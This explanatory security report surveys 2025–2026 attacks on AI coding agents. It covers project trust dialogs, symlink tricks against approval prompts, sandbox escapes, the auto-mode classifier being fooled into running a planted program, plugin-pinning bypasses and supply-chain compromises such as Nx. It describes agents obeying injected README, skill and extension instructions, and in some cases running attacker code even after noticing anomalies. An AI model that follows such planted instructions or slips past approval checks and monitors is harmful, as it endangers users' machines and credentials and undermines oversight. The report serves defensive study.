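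Adversa AI also points out that Claude Code's warnings are inconsistent. If a project tries to turn off permission checks, Claude Code shows a red warning with "No, exit" selected. If a project approves its own MCP servers, there is no red warning, though the servers start immediately and without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence. This explains why the warnings differ, but it doesn't help a user know what is about to run. Adversa AI's claim that users misread the dialog is plausible, but it didn't test this.

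A build pipeline may have nobody present to answer the dialog. Anthropic's official connection to GitHub's build service runs Claude Code without it, so these jobs have no security boundary if the dialog is meant to be that boundary. The connection also enables the project's MCP servers automatically. In Adversa AI's test, a hostile server started this way and sent out the job's environment variables, including a secret the researchers had planted. Adversa AI advises against running Claude Code in these jobs on changes proposed by strangers. On a developer's own machine, an administrator can block a project's MCP servers with a settings file outside the project that overrides any settings in the download.

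### Changes after the user has said yes

Reading the trust dialog carefully helps only if the project's settings don't change afterward. Suppose a developer trusts a shared project in January, when its settings are harmless. In July, an attacker uses a colleague's stolen login to change the command that starts one of the project's MCP servers. When the developer downloads the latest version and opens the agent, it runs the new command without asking.

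The security firm Mindgard reported this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in February 2026. It is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something once and keeps relying on the result after the thing has changed. Mindgard found nine other ways to exploit it in Claude Code. In Codex, a changed settings file could also alter the sandbox and the approval rules.

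All three vendors confirmed the behaviour and closed the reports without treating it as a vulnerability. Anthropic said that trusting a folder includes trusting its future contents, and that users should rely on normal practices such as code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI also said that the user had already trusted the project. It added that several tools might each ask about the same change, and that repeated questions could cause approval fatigue, where people stop reading and accept everything. Google called the behaviour intended.

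Mindgard answers that the dialog doesn't mention that approval covers future changes, including those by people who haven't joined the project yet. It doubts that code review is enough, because a reviewer could miss one changed word in a proposal that touches forty files, or not know that the word starts a program. It also argues that prompt fatigue is unlikely, because these settings rarely change once a project is running and most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. That is an estimate, but it fits how teams use such files.

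The proposed remedy is for the agent to calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, when the user approves a project. It would do this for each settings file and any scripts those files refer to. At every start, the agent would check the hashes again, and if one had changed, show the difference and ask for approval again. Mindgard says Codex already hashes its project settings but doesn't use the hash to withdraw trust. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex puts a project's hooks through a second trust review but starts the project's MCP servers without one.

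Other vendors treat such changes as a security matter. In 2025, Cursor tied its approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so an attacker could keep the name and change the command (CVE-2025-54136). Cursor accepted this as a vulnerability and released a fix within 13 days, according to Mindgard. Microsoft's documentation for VS Code says users must confirm their trust again when an MCP server's configuration changes.

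The vendors have a point about what trust in a project involves, since someone who can change its settings can usually change its test scripts too, and a new approval for settings wouldn't stop the agent from running those scripts. But the approval would cover the commands a developer is least likely to expect, which start as soon as the agent opens, before the developer has asked it to do anything.

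Vendors can also change their minds about which flaws are their responsibility. In 2026, Mindgard told Cursor that opening a folder could run a program planted there with the same filename as Git's. Cyber Security News reports that Cursor first rejected this as out of scope, saying customers are responsible for the projects they open. Cursor later said it had dealt with the flaw on 13 July, just before Mindgard published its findings. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-63093, with a severity score of 8.7.

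## Approval prompts and sandboxes that fail to hold

Once a developer has trusted a project, other barriers are supposed to control what the agent does at each step. An approval prompt is meant to block risky actions until the user agrees. It works only if the prompt describes the action correctly, the action waits for the answer, and the user reads the prompt.

A sandbox is meant to keep the agent within a fixed boundary, even if an attacker controls the model. This works only if the software sets the boundary correctly and nothing outside it acts on files the agent leaves inside.

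An auto mode replaces the user with an automated reviewer that doesn't tire. This works only if the reviewer receives enough information to judge an action and can recognise when the action is dangerous. In 2026, researchers found products in which each of these conditions was not met.

### GhostApproval

A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file name that points to another file, so a program that writes to the link changes the other file. Symlinks have many ordinary uses, but attackers have abused them since the early days of Unix.

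In February 2026, Maor Dokhanian of the cloud security firm Wiz tested coding agents against an old trick that disguises one file as another. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July, describes the attack. A malicious project contains project_settings.json, which looks like a settings file but is a link to the file that lists which keys may log in to the developer's computer. The setup instructions in the project's README include adding a line to the settings, and that line is the attacker's key. When the developer asks the agent to follow the README, the agent adds the line, and the attacker can log in without a password if the computer accepts remote logins.

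The attack worked on all six products that Wiz tested, but they gave the user different chances to stop it.

| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button, after the agent had written the file | AWS released a fix on 27 May (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Claude Code | A prompt that named only the link | Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model |
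| Augment | No prompt and no Undo button | Augment acknowledged the report in February but announced no fix |
| Cursor | A preview of the edit under the link's name | Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt that named only the link | Google released a fix on 22 May and was considering a CVE entry |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons, after the agent had written the file | Windsurf's maker, Cognition, acknowledged the report on 23 June but announced no fix |

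Windsurf and Amazon Q applied the edit before the user answered the prompt, so rejecting it could only undo the change, and reading the prompt carefully would not have prevented the attack. Augment also read files through links without asking the user. In one test, it followed a link to fake Amazon cloud credentials outside the project and showed them in the chat.

In several products, the model detected the problem. Claude's reasoning identified the supposed settings file as a configuration file for the terminal, but the approval prompt read only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" The harness can fix this without a more capable model by checking where a link leads before it shows the prompt. Wiz recommends doing this, warning the user if the target is outside the project, and writing nothing until the user has answered.

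### Whether a misinformed user has agreed

Anthropic answered Wiz within a day. It argued that the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and had then explicitly approved the edit. In its view, if the project turned out to be malicious, the user had made a bad decision, but Claude Code had done what the user allowed.

Wiz accepts that this position is coherent but objects that consent requires accurate information. A user who sees the name of a harmless project file can't make a meaningful decision about a change to the computer's login keys.

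Anthropic's argument is stronger for the trust dialog than for the edit prompt. Someone who trusts a folder may reasonably bear some responsibility for its contents, but the file that changes here is outside that folder. If trusting the folder were enough to approve every edit, the agent would have no reason to ask about individual ones.

Wiz also points out that AWS, Google and Cursor treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. Google's agreement is weaker support because Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* mentions.

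Anthropic and Wiz also disagree about when Claude Code began warning users about symlinks. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that the edit and write dialogs had included a symlink warning since version 2.1.32. After an internal security review, Anthropic had released that version on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and says that versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve symlinks and warn the user. Both accounts could be true if the warning existed but didn't appear in the situation Wiz tested.

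### SymJack

Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) describes another symlink attack from the same spring that bears on this dispute. The project's instruction file tells the agent to copy files labeled as tutorial videos from one folder to another. The files actually contain settings, and the destinations are links to the agent's configuration files. The user approves what looks like a harmless copy, and the agent overwrites its configuration. The next time the agent starts, it launches an MCP server chosen by the attacker. The configuration files are empty before the copy, so a developer who inspected them after downloading the project would find nothing wrong.

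Adversa AI used a copy command because the agents' own editing tools had some warnings about sensitive files. For a terminal command, the approval prompt showed the command's text but did not identify the file it would change. The attack succeeded against the terminal versions of Claude Code, Gemini, Antigravity, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Codex, and against xAI's Grok Build. In a build pipeline that approves actions automatically, it needed no click.

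No vendor accepted the report as a new vulnerability. Anthropic said its programme excluded symlinks that bypass permission prompts. OpenAI called the attack theoretical and noted that the user approves the copy. Google described it as users attacking themselves, although it had fixed GhostApproval in Antigravity only days before Adversa AI published. Cursor said another researcher had already reported the underlying flaw. GitHub and xAI had not answered.

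Even so, Adversa AI got no warning when the copy overwrote the project's settings in Claude Code 2.1.128, but did get one in 2.1.129. Anthropic's February warning may have covered the editing tools but not terminal commands. That would explain SymJack, but not Wiz's result, because the prompt Wiz quotes is for an edit. Adversa AI says the editing tools' warnings were based on the link's name instead of its target. This favours Wiz's account, but Adversa AI's own attack used terminal commands, so its statement doesn't establish which versions were safe.

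The new warnings were also incomplete. For a project's MCP settings, Claude Code still displayed the name of the link. For login keys, it named the sensitive folder only in the option to always allow access, so a user who chose the ordinary "Yes" could easily miss it.

### DuneSlide

Cursor 2 ran terminal commands without asking the user and relied on a sandbox to keep them harmless. In *DuneSlide*, Ravia (2026), who leads the AI research team at the security firm Cato Networks, describes two ways for injected text to disable that sandbox. The user only had to make an innocent request that led the agent to read the attacker's text, for example in a web search result or a reply from an MCP server.

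The first flaw (CVE-2026-50548) was in how Cursor decided where a command could write. The sandbox let a command write to its working directory, the folder it runs in. This was normally the project folder, but the model could choose a different one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) confirms that this could make folders outside the project writable. An attacker could get the agent to choose the folder containing Cursor's sandbox program and overwrite that program. Later commands would then run without a sandbox.

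The second flaw (CVE-2026-50549) was in a check against the trick used in GhostApproval. Before writing to a file, Cursor followed any symlink to see whether its target was inside the project. If it couldn't determine the target, it used the location of the link itself, which was inside the project, and allowed the write. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-50549*, an attacker could make the check fail by using a target that didn't exist or by having the agent remove permission to read part of the path. Refusing to write whenever the check failed would have prevented this attack.

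In both cases, the attacker could influence the information Cursor used to set or check the boundary. Ravia points out that a remote attacker normally can't choose a program's working directory or create symlinks on someone else's computer. With a coding agent, an attacker can do both by injecting text, so ordinary programming mistakes that used to be hard to reach become serious. Both flaws have a severity score of 9.8.

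Cato reported the flaws to Cursor on 19 February 2026. Cursor rejected the reports four days later because its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers, even when the server belonged to a normal service such as the project-management tool Linear. Ravia then went directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports. Version 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws.

Wiz says CVE-2026-50549 was fixed on 5 June, but Ravia says the flaw received its number that day. The number covers both an attack in which the user approves a misleading edit and one in which the agent never asks for approval. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) scores the flaw as needing no user interaction.

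### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

An agent can obey every rule of its sandbox and still cause code to run outside it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings by the firm Pillar Security in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of the seven, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox then acted on it.

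One of the Cursor flaws, for example, involved the folder where a Python project often keeps its own copy of the interpreter, the program that runs Python code. The sandbox let the agent change files in that folder. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, looked for interpreters and started the ones it found to identify them. If the agent had replaced the interpreter, the extension ran the replacement with the user's full privileges.

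The researchers sort the findings into four patterns:

- **Project files that run code.** Besides the Python flaw, Cursor had similar problems with Git's settings and with a hook file. In Antigravity, the agent could write a task file that the editor later ran by itself, even in the product's Secure Mode.
- **Sandboxes that list what is forbidden.** Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed everything that its rules didn't block, and the rules had missed some features of the operating system.
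- **Commands trusted by name.** Codex let the agent use a Git command without approval because it normally just displays information. With certain arguments, the same command could run code.
- **Powerful background services.** Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, has a service with wide access to the computer. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI let the agent send requests to this service, which could then do things forbidden to the agent.

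Cursor fixed the flaws in its Python, Git and hook handling, and OpenAI paid a high-severity reward for the Git flaw in Codex. Cohen and colleagues also list the Docker problem as fixed. Google lowered the severity of both Antigravity findings because an attacker must first get the user to trust a project containing hidden instructions. That requirement makes an attack less likely, but a sandbox is meant for cases where an injection has already succeeded.

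Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of activity, so it has an interest in finding that sandboxes are not enough. But the vendors' fixes and advisories support the individual findings. The researchers recommend asking for explicit approval when an agent creates or changes a file that other programs will execute. This would add prompts, though only for a small group of files.

### Approval fatigue and the move to auto modes

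An accurate prompt doesn't help if the user approves it without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Users seem to look harder at plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval.

To measure how well people review approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. They did coding work in a prepared environment without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers did not refuse, and allowed six that testers refused.

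Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but that can't be the whole explanation, since most testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Developers might be more careful with their own machines, so the 13.6% catch rate may be too low.

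In IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks*, Dokhanian said he would use the strictest settings and try to audit everything the tools do. Few people seem to work that way. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. For those users, the alternative to auto mode is no review.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, explains the design. Read-only tools, searches and edits to files inside the project run without review. A separate model, called the classifier, reviews most other actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Text injected into a web page therefore can't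 reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. The disadvantage is that when the agent wants to run a file, the classifier may not have the file's contents.

Anthropic justified the exception for edits by saying the user can review them later through version control. Pillar's findings show that this reasoning is weak, because another program may act on a changed file before anyone reviews it.

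In the March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond the user's request, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of important systems. It then strengthened the classifier with help from the safety research company Apollo Research, and the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic repeated its warning in August.

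A separate stress test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions across 128 scenarios. File edits inside the project were one way around the classifier. The scenarios were ambiguous, so the result doesn't measure how often auto mode fails in everyday work.

The test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded is weak evidence for auto mode, because only 0.09% of the attacks worked on the same generation of Claude models even with permission checks turned off. Codex provides better evidence about automated review. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access, and 5.83% of the time under auto-review, Codex's equivalent of auto mode. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model rather than adapting them to the systems being tested.

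### A security review that runs the attacker's program

On 8 July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack on both auto modes. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. They ran both agents on Linux in an ordinary installation, without plugins, hooks, MCP servers or special configuration files.

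The researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up geographical locations, and added several files. They asked the agents to test its security. The README recommended running a script as a routine security check. The script mentioned well-known testing tools but also started a program the researchers had planted. Harmless source code beside the program made it look legitimate. The agents inspected the files, decided they were safe, and ran the program without asking the user, which gave the researchers remote code execution.

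The attack was designed for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program.

The AI Now Institute says it repeated the attack successfully many times but gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible on these versions, not how often it would work. The demonstration ended once the program was running, and the researchers did not try to break out of a sandbox.

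Auto mode let this program run, which is surprising because Anthropic's default rules in March required the classifier to block code copied from outside projects. The reason may be that the classifier sees neither the README nor the script's contents. It sees that a user has asked for security testing and that an agent is trying to run a security script, which looks like a reasonable way to do the job.

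Khlaaf and Milanov compare their attack with a cruder one from May, in which the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, hid an instruction telling coding agents to delete the library's tests and code. Claude Code detected and stopped that attack. The README in the geopy attack contained the sort of advice found in legitimate projects' instructions for contributors, with no obvious order to do harm.

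Companies routinely check open-source packages for security flaws before using them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI promote their agents for finding flaws in such code. A defender who suspects an attacker has tampered with a package may give it to an agent, and the agent may start the attack it was supposed to detect. If a build pipeline checks every new version this way, there may be nobody watching when the attack starts. Neither company's disclosure policy covered the attack, but the institute informed both.

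Other researchers have also got hostile code past automated reviewers. PromptArmor showed Codex's reviewer approving a malicious package, whose installation script then ran outside the sandbox. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that after auto mode became the default in Claude Code, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that he says works 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful code. The 80% figure comes from a small sample. Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports three or four successes in five runs for each version of the attack.

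The AI Now Institute concludes from its demonstration that AI agents are unfit for safety-critical and national-security work. It advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. It doesn't think human approval solves the problem, because people under time pressure stop paying attention.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disagrees that this rules out AI for defence. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*) that the problem is one common setup, in which the same process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to a sensitive environment, with only a classifier to protect it. He recommends separating these powers.

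The geopy attack partly supports him, because an agent that could only read the files could not have started the program. But security testing often involves running the code, for instance to confirm a suspected flaw, so a read-only agent would be less useful to a defender. Running the code in a sandbox on a machine with no valuable data would limit the damage. Khlaaf and Milanov reply that sandboxes have flaws too, and cite two in Claude Code's sandbox. To escape a sandbox, however, an attacker would also have to find and exploit such a flaw, which their demonstration did not require.

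## Plugins, extensions and updates as a way in

A developer who never opens a stranger's project can still receive hostile code through an add-on. An extension adds features to a code editor. Anthropic's extension, for example, puts Claude Code inside VS Code and similar editors. A plugin adds abilities to the agent and can include hooks, MCP servers, scripts and skills (packaged instructions for a particular kind of task). Developers usually get both from online marketplaces, and updates often install automatically.

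### From the author to the user's machine

A plugin passes from its author to a marketplace, which may review it, and then to the user, who installs it and later receives updates. An attacker can interfere at every step, starting with the author. The security firm AIR published a test plugin that spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed.

Attackers can also take over add-ons that people already trust, which the firm AIR calls SkillJacking. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, AIR found 925 skills in active use that attackers had hijacked from their original maintainers. Those skills had reached 134,000 agents, but that figure doesn't count how many machines attackers damaged.

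An attacker can imitate a well-known add-on in a marketplace. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes a 2025 case that the security company Kaspersky investigated. A developer using Cursor wanted an extension for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A fake extension with the same description and logo as the real one ranked fourth in the search results, while the real one ranked eighth, possibly because the fake had been updated more recently. The fake installed software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and the developer lost $500,000. After the marketplace removed it, another fake appeared under the real author's name, but with a lowercase L replaced by a capital I, which looks identical in Cursor's font.

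The first fake came from Open VSX, a marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. Cursor and several other editors rely on it because Microsoft doesn't let them use the VS Code marketplace. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced that the foundation would scan extensions automatically at publication. Imitations still got through the following summer. The Hacker News' *Open VSX Removes 77 Malicious Evil Twin Extensions Exfiltrating Developer Data* (2026) reports that someone uploaded 77 in one week. Most sent out little more than the computer's name, but 19 also sent details of the project that was open and the build service in use. This was labelled "anonymous usage metrics" in the code. Many legitimate extensions also collect usage data, which may make this kind of spying hard for a scanner to detect.

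Skills are harder to review than ordinary code because the harmful part can be a paragraph of English. In February 2026, the security firm Snyk published a scan of 3,984 skills from two public collections. It found at least one critical problem in 534 (13.4%), but human reviewers confirmed only 76 malicious payloads. The 534 include skills with careless mistakes, such as exposed passwords, so 13.4% is not the share written to attack users.

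Once a harmful skill is in place, the agent may well follow it. Vaughan (2026), in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, describes an experiment in which Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 hostile skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code. The day after Yang and colleagues submitted their paper, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's maker published a shared format for plugins. The format saves plugin authors work, but it could let an attacker reach several vendors' users with one malicious plugin.

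Users approve a plugin once, when they install it. Red Hat (2026) points out that every part of a Claude Code plugin runs with the user's full permissions and no sandbox. A skill can call a command, which starts a script, which contacts an MCP server, without the user approving each step. Red Hat also warns about plugins with no fixed version. Installing one fetches whatever its repository contains at that moment, so a malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

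### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces try to prevent this by pinning each plugin to the exact version a reviewer approved. Git identifies each saved snapshot of a project by a commit hash, a 40-character string calculated from its contents. The marketplace lists the hash of the approved snapshot, and the agent should install only that snapshot, even if the author later changes the repository.

On 17 September 2026, AIR published Plugin4Shell, a way to bypass pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agents requested the approved snapshot but never checked which one they received.

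In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack exploits the way Git handles names. A branch is a named line of development that can change at any time, and Git allows a branch name that looks exactly like a commit hash. Suppose a marketplace approves a harmless snapshot of a plugin. Someone who controls the plugin's repository can create a branch named with the snapshot's hash, put different code there and make it the default branch. When the agent requests the hash, Git finds both the snapshot and the branch, and uses the branch. The agent then installs the attacker's code and reports that it installed the approved version.

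Gemini CLI downloaded the correct snapshot but used a temporary Git label, FETCH_HEAD, to choose which files to write to disk. An attacker could name the default branch FETCH_HEAD and substitute other code. In all four agents, one extra line would stop the attack by comparing the installed snapshot with the pinned one and aborting if they differ.

AIR calls the flaw zero-click because the victim doesn't have to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace approves a new version and changes the pin, the agent repeats the faulty step. An attacker could therefore submit a harmless update, wait for approval, and deliver different code to people who installed the plugin months earlier.

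AIR overstates the risk when it says that anyone who installs marketplace plugins with a major coding agent is exposed. The version of the attack that works on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot requires a code host that accepts branch names resembling hashes. GitHub rejects such names, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. The attacker must also control the plugin's repository. AIR demonstrated working attacks on all four agents, but this isn't evidence that criminals have used the flaw.

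AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. They responded as follows.

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix by 21 September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the tool and will not fix it |

On 6 October, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gave the same version numbers for the fixes in Claude Code and Codex. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, responded that its platform blocks the misleading names. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' reply that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. GitHub's block therefore covers only its own repositories, and the flaw remains in Copilot.

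Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, which doesn't use this pinning system. The bypass can't work there, but without some other check, users can't be sure they are getting the version someone reviewed.

A marketplace could reduce the risk by refusing plugins from hosts that allow these names. It still can't guarantee what reaches the user, because the agent does the final step on the user's machine. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, both of which it says were unaffected, so it benefits from concern about other marketplaces. But Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products after AIR's reports, which supports the technical finding.

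### The dispute over commands in MCP software

In April 2026, the security firm OX Security argued that Anthropic's official software libraries for MCP start servers on a user's machine unsafely. The libraries run whatever command they receive, even if it doesn't start an MCP server.

OX found products in which an outsider could influence that command, for instance by filling in a web form or using prompt injection to make an agent edit its settings. It ran commands on six live services. It also submitted a harmless test entry to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it. OX wanted Anthropic to restrict commands in the libraries, because a single change there would protect the many products built on them.

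Anthropic declined to change the protocol, replying that the behaviour was expected and that developers who use the libraries are responsible for checking what they pass to them. The libraries do need some way to start a program, and a library alone can't distinguish a user's command from an attacker's. Still, OX showed that many developers had not made the necessary checks, and safer defaults would leave each developer with fewer checks to get right. OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers refers to possible exposure, not actual break-ins.

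A flaw in the coding agent OpenCode raised a similar question about responsibility, although the user had not asked to run a local program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* reports Pillar Security's finding that a remote MCP server could run code on a user's Windows machine while the user was logging in to the server. The server supplied the login page's web address, and OpenCode passed it to PowerShell, the Windows command program, which could treat part of the address as a command.

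Anomaly, which makes OpenCode, said malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. It still fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 on 28 September, but without a CVE entry or a security notice. Security teams often use CVE entries to find software that needs updating, so some may not know they are running a vulnerable version. Pillar itself assigned the flaw's severity score of 9.8.

Anthropic's position is easier to defend than Anomaly's because a user who adds a local MCP server has chosen to run a program, whereas connecting to a remote server means agreeing only to exchange data with it.

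### Amazon Q and Nx

In July 2025, an attacker got a hostile instruction into Amazon's official Q Developer extension for VS Code. An access token with excessive permissions let the attacker add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS published the result as version 1.84.0. The instruction told the Amazon Q agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

AWS said that a syntax error prevented the code from running and that the attack had not affected any customer's resources. Users had installed the extension almost a million times, but that total covers all versions, not just this one. The confirmed harm was a compromised release, though the attack could have done much more damage. Checking the publisher would not have protected anyone, because Amazon did publish the release.

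The attack on Nx a month later did succeed. Nx is a popular tool for managing large JavaScript projects. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to put malicious versions on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, where they remained for about five hours. During installation, a script looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on the victim's machine. It started them with permission checks turned off and gave them a plain-English prompt to find files that might contain cryptocurrency wallets or login keys.

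The script uploaded what it collected to public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets there. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. The script collected GitHub and npm tokens without using AI, and the agents helped search for files whose locations the attackers didn't know.

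Approval prompts could not stop the attack because the attackers' code was already running and set the agents' settings itself. An automated attacker called hackerbot-claw later used the same method through a malicious editor extension. According to Pillar Security, the extension started every major coding agent in its most permissive mode.

### TeamPCP

In 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used one compromised tool to reach the next. In March, it tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that many companies use in their build pipelines, and stole credentials from machines that ran it. Days later, it published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to AI models. These versions searched for login keys and cloud credentials.

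The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for only a few hours. A developer at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack when his computer froze. A mistake in the malware had made it start so many copies of itself that the machine ran out of memory, and he might not have noticed the attack otherwise. LiteLLM was on his computer only because an MCP server running in Cursor depended on it and had automatically downloaded the newest version.

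Some of the harm is well established. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, traced a theft of data from the European Commission's cloud account to the Trivy compromise. The recruiting company Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it and said it was one of thousands of affected companies. The figure of thousands comes from Mercor and is not a count of verified victims. LiteLLM's tens of millions of monthly downloads are an even worse measure of harm, because most were of uncompromised versions.

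In attacks from late April that researchers attributed to the same group, a worm spread through JavaScript packages. It also added hooks to the Claude Code settings of projects it could change, so the malware would run the next time a developer started a session there. Someone who had never installed an infected package could therefore get the malware from a colleague's project.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

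On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace delivered malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The copies appeared under the official listing, so the attack did not depend on users mistaking an imitation for the real extension. Cursor estimated that the copies affected at most 5,000 users.

Cursor later traced the attack to a stolen access key belonging to Fireworks AI, one of its suppliers. Radar Digital reports in *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) that the key gave the attacker access to Cursor's data and systems in several stages. According to Cursor's statement in Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026), the exposed data included another credential, which the attacker used to put the copies directly on the cache that supplies the marketplace. The attacker therefore didn't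 need access to Anthropic's publishing account, and any review of new submissions would have missed the change.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports the security firm Phorion's analysis of a malicious extension. Its code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in to the computer over SSH, a standard system for remote access. It then opened a connection to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could connect back. The malware retried this connection about once a minute and set itself to restart after a reboot.

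It sent the attacker the names of the computer and its user, the user's email address in Git, and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or keys. An attacker could still use the variable names to work out which machines were worth returning to.

The attacker could not have returned to many of the machines, because the backdoor needs SSH, which is often off, and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights to turn it on. On macOS, a faulty check also made the malware skip trying to turn SSH on. Phorion warns that the backdoor would still work on a Mac where remote login was already on or the user turned it on later. Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline, which cut its connection to infected machines and stopped the flow of data.

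Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that the malware added keys, installed its startup files and sent out information, even where remote access failed. This harm is confirmed. Passwords or source code may also have been stolen through the backdoor, which Cursor said the limited data collection didn't rule out. The figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on the users affected, not a count of computers the attacker entered.

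Early reports disagreed about where the malicious copies had appeared. Phorion said it had found one on Open VSX, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed this. Cursor later said the attacker had changed Cursor's own cache, which supports Sharma. Microsoft found no malicious copy in its marketplace or on npm, and Anthropic told Microsoft that its own systems had not been compromised.

Sharma also pointed out that agents and automatic updates now install many extensions without a person choosing them. "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real," he told Help Net Security. If Anthropic had signed the extension, the editor could have detected the change by checking the signature before installation, unless the attacker also had the signing key.

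Phorion's early analysis named only version 2.1.313, but Cursor's notice also lists 2.1.312, so searching only for 2.1.313 could miss an infected machine. Removing the extension isn't enough, because the malware leaves separate programs behind. Cursor told users to look for a login key labelled "svc-telemetry", disconnect affected machines from the network, and use a different, trusted computer to replace every credential those machines could reach.

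## Credentials held by agents, on laptops and in build pipelines

Cursor advises replacing every credential that an infected machine could reach, which can be a lot of work for someone who uses a coding agent. These include the developer's own credentials, the API key billed for using the model, and the tokens for every service connected to the agent. A thief who copies one can usually use it from another computer, without the agent.

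Credentials differ in what they give access to. A thief with a stolen model key can use the model at the owner's expense. A stolen GitHub token may let the thief read or change private code, depending on its permissions. A publishing token is among the worst to lose, because its holder can release a new version of a program to everyone who installs it.

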